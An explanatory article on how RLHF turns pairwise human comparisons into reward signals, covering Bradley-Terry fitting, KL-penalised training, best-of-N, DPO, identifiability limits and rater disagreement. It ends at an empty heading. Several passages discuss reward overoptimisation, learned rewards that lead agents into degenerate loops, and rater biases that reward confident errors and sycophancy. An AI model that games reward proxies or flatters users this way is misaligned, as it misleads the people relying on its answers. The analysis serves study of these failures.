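# What pairwise human comparisons reveal about where training is taking a model, and the limits of RLHF reward signals

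## How does a choice between two answers become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. In its standard form, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a second network to them, which gives any answer a single score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The method is useful because it works for qualities nobody can define in code. For example, it is hard to specify what makes advice sensible, but most people can say which of two pieces of advice they would rather have received.

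The modern version began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A choice typically took three to five seconds, and after 900 of them, less than an hour's work, a simulated robot could do a series of backflips without anyone having written a formula for a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang,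 Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same method to train a general assistant, InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors making the judgements. Those contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From two answers to a label

The process starts with a language model that already gives passable answers. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, and trained it further on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers written by people. The resulting model is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects an agent's actions. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, so the same question can get different answers.

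Suppose someone asks why their bread comes out dense. Answer A names the most likely cause, too short a rise, and explains how to fix it. Answer B lists eight possible causes in no particular order. Suppose the base policy gives only these two answers, each half the time. (A real policy spreads its probability over vastly more answers, but using two keeps the arithmetic simple.) A person called a rater compares A and B side by side and chooses A. The record of this choice, called a pairwise preference label, consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

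Developers collect these comparisons in different ways. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie, which counted as half a preference for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the pair was dropped. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers and then split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. Some early interfaces offered an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their developers still reduced the rating to a binary choice before fitting the reward model.

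Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong. A rater could prefer A to B even if the bread was dense because the yeast was dead, a cause that A never mentions.

### Fitting the reward model

Say that 100 raters compare A with B and 75 choose A. The next step turns that proportion into scores, and it needs an assumption about how scores and choices are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it holds that

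$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of choosing A equal A's score minus B's. Odds of 75 to 25 are three to one, so A's score is higher than B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

Only the difference between two scores has meaning, so scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101.10 and 100. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

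To find the scores from data, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to what raters in fact chose. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

For the bread question, with $d$ for the gap, the average loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\log\sigma(-d)$. A gap of zero, which predicts a coin toss, gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives a higher loss, 0.80, because it assigns a probability of only 5% to the choice that a quarter of the raters made. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, which is zero when the predicted share matches the observed one, at $d = \ln 3$. The loss there is 0.56, and no choice of scores can bring it lower because 25 raters chose B. The formula is the same whether those 25 were careless or simply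 like lists.

The scores come from a neural network instead of being fitted separately for each answer, because a network can also score answers no rater has read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which engineers take a pretrained language model, replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to lower the loss. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on labels for about 33,000 prompts. The final training stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so every reward in that stage was the network's extrapolation. OpenAI's account of its 2020 work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences", fitted to a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries.

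### Training the policy

Once there is a reward model, training becomes a loop. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers that score better than expected more probable. Most early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy.

If that were all, the best policy for the bread question would be to give A every time, since A has the higher score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the base policy $\pi_0$. They measure the drift with the KL divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, written $K$ here. The policy that training aims for is the one that maximises

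$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,K(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty for drift small relative to the reward. (Many papers instead use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of this quantity.) Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that text, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

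One can see what the best policy looks like by following a single answer. After the penalty, the net reward for an answer is $r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$. As A becomes more common its net reward shrinks, while B's net reward grows as B becomes rarer. It pays to move probability from B to A until the two are level, and after that it does not. Setting the net reward equal to the same constant for every answer and solving for $\pi$ gives

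$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take each answer's base probability, multiply it by $e^{\beta r}$, and rescale.

If A scores 1.10 and B scores 0, the multipliers at $\beta = 1$ are 3 and 1, so a policy that started with an even split now gives A 75% of the time. The net reward is 0.69 for both answers (1.10 − 0.41 for A and 0 + 0.69 for B). A policy that always gave A would average more raw reward, 1.10 against 0.82, but its drift penalty would be 0.69 instead of 0.13. At $\beta = 2$ the multipliers are 9 and 1, and A's share rises to 90%.

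| Optimisation pressure β | Multiplier on A relative to B | Share of A if the base policy gives it 50% | Share of A if the base policy gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 81 | 98.8% | 45% |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the raters' own 75% only because it started out giving A and B equally often. As $\beta$ increases, it gives A more often than raters chose it, and B's share falls from one in four to one in ten and then to almost nothing. The last column uses the same labels, and therefore the same scores, but A starts from a base probability of 1%, and the policy at $\beta = 2$ still gives B more than nine times in ten. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

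PPO only approximates the ideal solution described above, because it uses a finite number of samples and trains a network in which changing the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy. It draws N answers from the base policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the case in the bread example where the base policy gives A and B equally often. B is chosen only if all N draws are B, so A is chosen with probability $1 - 1/2^N$, which is 75% for two draws and about 94% for four. The method uses only the order of the scores. If the raters had split 51 to 49, best-of-2 would still give A 75% of the time, whereas training at $\beta = 1$ would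 give it 51% of the time. Researchers had usually computed the drift of best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For two draws the formula gives 0.19, while the true drift in the bread example is 0.13. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true drift can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which is the drift of a policy that always gives the same one of the two answers.

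Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does train the policy, using the same labels, but does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the solution above and turned it round, so that the score appears as a function of the policy: $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that one can minimise directly on the policy:

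$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

For the bread question at $\beta = 2$, the loss is lowest when half the policy's log-odds of A equal $\ln 3$, which gives odds of nine to one, the same 90% as before. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run because it doesn't require sampling from the policy during training. However, it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it matches ordinary RLHF only at the ideal optimum, so real training runs with the two methods can produce different policies.

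### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. For tasks without a checkable answer, many have turned to rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics break quality down into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one at a time before the results are combined into a single score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checks are unavailable. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

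The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has a language model evaluate the answers using a rubric. Other developers still employ people to compare answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Neither document gives quantities. AI raters, language models that make the comparison in a person's place, also supply some of the labels, and according to Lambert, outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. The mathematics of the training step is the same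 in each case, because the formula for $\pi_\beta$ holds for any score $r$, whether it came from contractors, a rubric or a unit test.

### Episodes, training runs and "direction"

"Trajectory" has two meanings in this literature. Christiano and colleagues use it for a sequence of an agent's observations and actions, from which they cut their short clips. One complete sequence is also called an episode. In the summarisation work, an episode was a single summary, and the reward arrived only when the policy ended it with an end-of-text marker. For InstructGPT, an episode was one prompt and one answer. But a model's trajectory can also mean the course of its training, the gradual change in the policy over a very large number of episodes (a million for OpenAI's summariser). A preference label compares two episodes, or pieces of them. The rater who preferred answer A to answer B about bread was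 not asked whether the model should answer nine in ten baking questions that way.

The word "direction" can also mean two things. It can mean what the labels favour, which is a fact about the raters. In the bread example, they favour A by three to one. It can also mean how the model's behaviour shifts as optimisation pressure grows. That shift depends on the base policy as well as the labels, and one can measure it by sampling answers. OpenAI's summariser showed the difference. Its raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and although no single comparison set a target length, the trained models converged on the longest length the task allowed.

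We can infer very little from the numbers about what goal, if any, the model has acquired. A policy that gives A 90% of the time could equally belong to a model that aims to get the baker a better loaf, one that aims at whatever scores well, or one that has no aim and only a habit of giving short, confident answers. All three behave identically on the bread question. Their behavior would differ on a prompt where the short, confident answer is wrong but raters like it anyway.

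## What would unlimited, perfectly honest comparisons tell us?

The best possible source of labels would be one rater who sees everything the model did, always answers honestly, keeps the same standards, and compares the same two episodes as many times as asked. Real raters fall short in every respect. The ideal case still matters because extra labelling can't settle any question that even this rater's choices would leave open. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and only partly identifiable if several values would fit that data equally well.

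### Differences in value, and the constants left over

Let $G$ be the total value the rater places on an episode. Even a rater with fixed standards sometimes makes mistakes, so the usual model gives the chance of choosing episode 1 over episode 2 as $\sigma\big(a\,[G_1 - G_2]\big)$. Here $a$ is the rater's sharpness, or how reliably they pick the higher-value episode. If the rater repeated each comparison endlessly, a developer would know each probability exactly and could calculate the gap $G_1 - G_2$ from the odds, as with the bread question.

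The choice probabilities for all pairs of episodes determine $G$ up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, because adding 100 to the value of every episode raises every policy's average by 100. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* before turning to raters who see only part of an episode. They credit it to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

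This assumes that the developer knows how sharp the rater is. A rater who is twice as sharp but sees gaps half as large would make the same choices, so if the sharpness is unknown, the comparisons can't determine the scale of the scores either. The scale affects the result of training with a drift penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimisation pressure $\beta$, but it doesn't change which policy has the highest average value.

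For chat models there is more than one free constant. Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that one can then add any number to all the scores for a prompt without changing a single predicted choice. (The term $Z(x)$ drops out of DPO for the same reason.) Suppose the rater compares A with B on the bread question, and C with D on a question about resetting a router. Here are two sets of scores for the four answers:

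| | Bread, A | Bread, B | Router, C | Router, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 1.1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Second set of scores | 6.1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Both sets predict that the rater picks A over B 75% of the time and C over D 88% of the time. But in the first set, both router answers score higher than both bread answers, and in the second they both score lower. No number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt could show which set is right. A real reward model does give each answer a specific score, but the overall level of its scores on a given prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise. A developer who ranks topics by average score to find the model's weak spots, or who throws away all answers below a fixed score, is relying on that level. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is safe, because each prompt's level shifts both policies' scores by the same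 amount.

Repeated comparisons of A with C would determine the gap between the two prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also argues for cross-prompt comparisons, but because the two answers tend to differ more in quality, which in theory makes the labels more accurate. However, raters would have to decide whether a piece of baking advice is better than a piece of router advice, and it isn't obvious that people have stable views about that. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds. In its model, where each answer has a mean score and a spread, two thresholds are enough to fix both the level and the scale.

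### What was each step worth?

Many models now act in several steps, and for them a developer may want to know which steps earned the total. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of this the ideal rater's choices reveal. Noisy comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward for each step, with two exceptions. Steps that can never occur in that environment can have any reward at all. The rewards for the other steps can also vary by what is known as potential shaping. Pick a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each situation $s$ the agent can be in, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

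$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends and the same at every starting point. When the agent leaves a situation, it loses whatever the potential added to its reward on entering.

Suppose a coding agent can either write a program immediately or write tests first and then a better program. We ignore discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and give the situation "tests written" a potential of 8.

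| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program at once | 7 | 7 |
| Write tests | 0 | 8 |
| Write the program after the tests | 10 | 2 |

Under both rewards, the quick route totals 7 and the careful route totals 10. The rater's choices between finished episodes are therefore identical, and so is the best policy, which is to write tests and then the program. If the session instead ends after one step, the best choice under the original reward is to write the program, for 7 instead of 0, but under the shaped reward it is to write tests, for 8 instead of 7. Potential shaping preserves the best policy only if the potential is zero at every point where an episode can end, and the shorter session violates that condition.

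Impossible steps cause a more direct problem. If the training environment had no command for deleting a user's files, the labels put no limit on the reward for deleting them, which matters once someone deploys the agent with that command available. Skalse and colleagues note that when the agent can reach very different situations in the new environment, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Other methods, including some that infer a reward by watching an expert, recover only the average reward of each action. For these, they prove that the learned reward for an action could be anything if the new environment responds even slightly differently to that action. Comparisons of episodes avoid this problem because the rater sees which outcome followed.

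For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, there are no intermediate steps, and potential shaping shrinks to the constant for each prompt.

### How much better, or only which is better?

A rater who always picks the better episode provides less information than one who sometimes gets it wrong, because perfect choices show the order of the episodes but not how far apart they are. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, that share determines the gap between them, but if the rater picks A every time, the gap could be any positive number.

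How much better one outcome is than another matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or in a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should not. In both cases, an infallible rater comparing the outcomes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so no number of these comparisons could determine whether the agent should gamble.

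Comparisons from a rater with a sharpness of 0.1 do settle it. This rater picks the safe result over the loss 73% of the time, and picks the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, but only 71% if it is worth 9. The developer only has to see which of the two shares is larger, and doesn't need to know the rater's sharpness. With a sharpness of 1, the information is still there in principle but very hard to extract, because the rater would wrongly reject the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons if it is worth 11 and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9.

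As Skalse and colleagues stress, all of this depends on the rater's slips following the assumed formula, in which the chance of a slip depends only on the gap in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers an honest rater who pays closer attention to some pairs than to others. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rater picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to spot. Each majority is correct, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B above A because B beat C by so much. Collecting more labels makes the scores more precise but leaves the ranking wrong. Xing also proves that, without further assumptions, no method can separate value, attention and habit using choice shares alone. For example, a near-even split could mean that two answers are almost equally good,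 or that they differ in a way that is hard to notice.

In practice, a pair often gets only one label, so we can't measure what share of comparisons each response would win. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF must then estimate how far apart two responses are entirely from how the reward model generalises between pairs. They added response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly. In simulations, this matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. The response times were also simulated, so the reduction in data could be smaller with real raters.

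### Judging an episode that isn't over

So far the rater has compared finished episodes. But the clips in the early robot experiments lasted a second or two, and a single reply in a long conversation is also a fragment. Even an honest rater has to decide what to judge in a fragment. Knox and colleagues describe a car that scrapes a wall but avoids a crash, and another that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. If the rater counts only what has happened so far, the second car is doing better. They also mention lottery tickets, which are usually a bad buy even when one happens to win. The table compares these cases under three accounts of what raters judge.

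| What the rater judges | Score of a fragment | Scraped and escaped, or about to crash? | Bought a winning ticket, or kept the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Reward so far | About to crash | Winning ticket |
| Bootstrapped return | Reward so far, plus the value the rater expects from there on | Escaped | Winning ticket |
| Regret | Minus the total by which each step fell short of the best step available | Escaped | Kept the money |

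Most reward learning assumes that people compare fragments by partial return, the total reward within each fragment. Knox and colleagues found that this assumption has a basic flaw in tasks that can end early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equal-length fragments by the same amount, so choices based on partial return don't change. But the agent now earns 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

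They then tested which account better fits people's choices. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with a 50-dollar reward for reaching the destination, a 50-dollar penalty for hitting a sheep, and a small cost for each move. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57 (lower is better), against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. Neither account predicted the choices especially well, but regret improved on the coin toss by nearly twice as much as partial return did.

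With about 180 labels or more, assuming regret and assuming partial return both led to near-optimal driving. With between about 18 and 90 labels, assuming regret did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips purely to help partial return, and without that batch, assuming partial return led to worse driving than moving at random. The experiment is good evidence that people consider where a fragment is heading, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret rather than bootstrapped return. The two accounts predict the same choices when the outcome of each move is certain, both fragments start in the same place, and the rater's expectations are correct.

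Expectations are often wrong, though, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024) designed the bootstrapped account in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* with that in mind. It has one function for the reward and another for what the rater expects to happen next, and a learner can fit both. They simulated two raters who each wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One falsely believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so the two labelled clips differently. The learner still recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the rater's expectations then cancelled out. The simulated raters followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, so the experiment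 shows that goals can be separated from beliefs in principle, but not that people choose this way.

Marklund and Van Roy also show how the wrong assumption leads to the wrong reward. From the same situation, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. In the clips, the first action happens to end in a state the rater values at 1, and the second in a state the rater values at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the first clip 82% of the time. If such pairs dominate the data, a learner that assumes partial return will assign the first action a higher reward than the second, even though it earns less.

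*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a worst-case example. An agent can reach a large prize only by passing through a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per visit. After the prize it returns to a waiting area, where it usually spends a long time. A rater who looks ahead favours clips that reach the stepping stone. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons of single moves, a learner that assumes partial return mistakes the long-run value of each place for its reward. The best policy under that learned reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever, losing 1 point every step, which is the lowest average any policy can get.

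*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reaches a milder conclusion for raters who choose by regret. A learner that assumes they choose by partial return learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and using that shortfall as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The two results differ because an agent rewarded by long-run value receives the stepping stone's value again each time it waits there, while an agent rewarded by shortfall is penalized for every step it waits. Even the milder result requires accurate estimates. The best action in each situation should score exactly zero, and if errors push the total around some loop above zero, the agent can gain by circling it forever.

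The same confusion could arise in conversation. Suppose an assistant asks the baker whether the yeast was fresh before giving advice. The question hasn't helped yet, but a rater may reasonably choose it because a better answer is likely to follow. If training treats the question as valuable in itself and adds up the reward over the conversation, an assistant that only asks questions could earn a high total reward. Developers of early chat models instead trained each reply to score well on its own. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes more sense if the score already includes what the rater expects from the rest of the conversation.

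### Answers nobody compared

"Unlimited" has meant both endless labels for each pair and labels for every possible pair here. For text, only the first is imaginable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens.

If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, raters don't need to compare every pair directly. Labels for A against B and for B against C also fix the score gap between A and C. Xing explains that a chain of compared pairs must link every answer to every other. If the answers fall into two groups with no comparison between them, each group has its own free constant, as two prompts do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same limit and adds that a reward learned this way can still produce useful policies.

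An answer that no rater has compared with anything is a group of its own. Suppose that once in a thousand tries, the base policy answers the bread question by citing a baking study that doesn't exist, and that this answer was never compared with another. Knowing exactly how often the rater picks A over B doesn't constrain its score at all. Two reward models that fit every label equally well could generalise differently, with one giving this answer −3 and the other giving it 3. At $\beta = 4$, the policy trained on the first would almost never cite the invented study, while the policy trained on the second would cite it about 80% of the time.

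## What does a rater's choice measure?

Unlike the judge in the previous section, real raters get tired and are inconsistent. Most are contractors or crowd workers, and some are users who vote casually. Two raters shown the same pair of answers often choose differently. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. In the other 27% or so of cases, the label depended on which contractor was given the pair.

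### How often do raters agree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the individual judgements behind two public datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores counts as that rater's preference. Raters preferred opposite answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

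Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three raters compare pairs on four fixed axes and choose one of four labels, two of which were kinds of tie. All three chose the same label for 70 of 100 pairs, compared with about six expected from random guessing.

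### Careless slips or different tastes?

An agreement rate of 73% fits two very different stories. Suppose first that all raters want the same thing, but each of them slips on 16% of comparisons. Two raters agree when both are right or both slip, which happens $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or 73%, of the time. Now suppose that nobody ever slips, but 16% of raters have the opposite taste to everyone else. Two raters picked at random again agree 73% of the time. Under the first story a developer should pay for more care, and under the second the developer is overruling a minority. (By the same arithmetic, four such raters would be unanimous on only half of all pairs, so MultiPref's 39% is no clear sign that agreement has got worse since InstructGPT.)

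Asking the same person twice can help distinguish these explanations. People with fixed tastes would always repeat their choice, while people who choose by mistake 16% of the time would repeat it only 73% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a small version of this test. Participants compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. Ties were allowed, so a switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. Still, people with fixed tastes would be unlikely to repeat only 68%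 of their choices, and differences between people can't explain the changes because each person was compared only with themselves.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize taste as a cause of disagreement between raters. They sorted samples of the disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Ambiguous requests were a cause in about a fifth. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it printed a command prompt. Mistakes that some raters missed or took less seriously were a cause in only 14% and 24%.

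The study concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error. This goes somewhat beyond its evidence, because almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one. When three of the researchers independently classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6). A rater's preference can also be real but too weak to produce consistent choices. A rater who slightly prefers short answers will choose the short one more often than not, but will sometimes choose the long one on a second look.

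A third possibility is that the rater has no opinion and answers because the form requires an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call this a "non-attitude", a term from survey research, where people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Few preference datasets ask anyone the same question twice, but two that record scores from 0 to 100 contain questions similar enough to check for consistency. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of the ratings of equivalent but reworded requests were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

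These are scores for single items, and some of the instability must come from people using the scale differently on different days, which a choice between two answers avoids. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. It is more worrying that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who gives nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent raters do tend to score requests as less harmful, their errors won't cancel out.

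### What else do raters reward?

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of rater disagreement and separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. A reward model can learn systematic biases in the same way, and researchers have documented several.

Length is the best-known influence on raters' choices, and the usual reference for it is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's summarisation raters tended to prefer longer summaries. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. The preference for length is only partly a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful material. It is also only an average, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in the sample Zhang and colleagues examined.

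The evidence on confident tone is more troubling. Hosking and colleagues had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to sound authoritative and persuasive and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers, told to check claims with Wikipedia or Google, marked any factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

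| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, and the crowd workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but only an enormous bias would produce the more than tenfold gap in the last row.

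In an earlier part of the study, separate groups rated overall quality from 1 to 5 and marked specific errors. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. Assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68, but this alone doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assured. Participants saw the answers in pairs and scored them without having to pick a winner, but a forced choice seems unlikely to make anyone better at noticing false statements.

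Another bias favours answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied it partly by analysing existing preference data. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Raters' choices therefore contribute to sycophancy even before any amplification by training.

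### Extracting the rewarded features automatically

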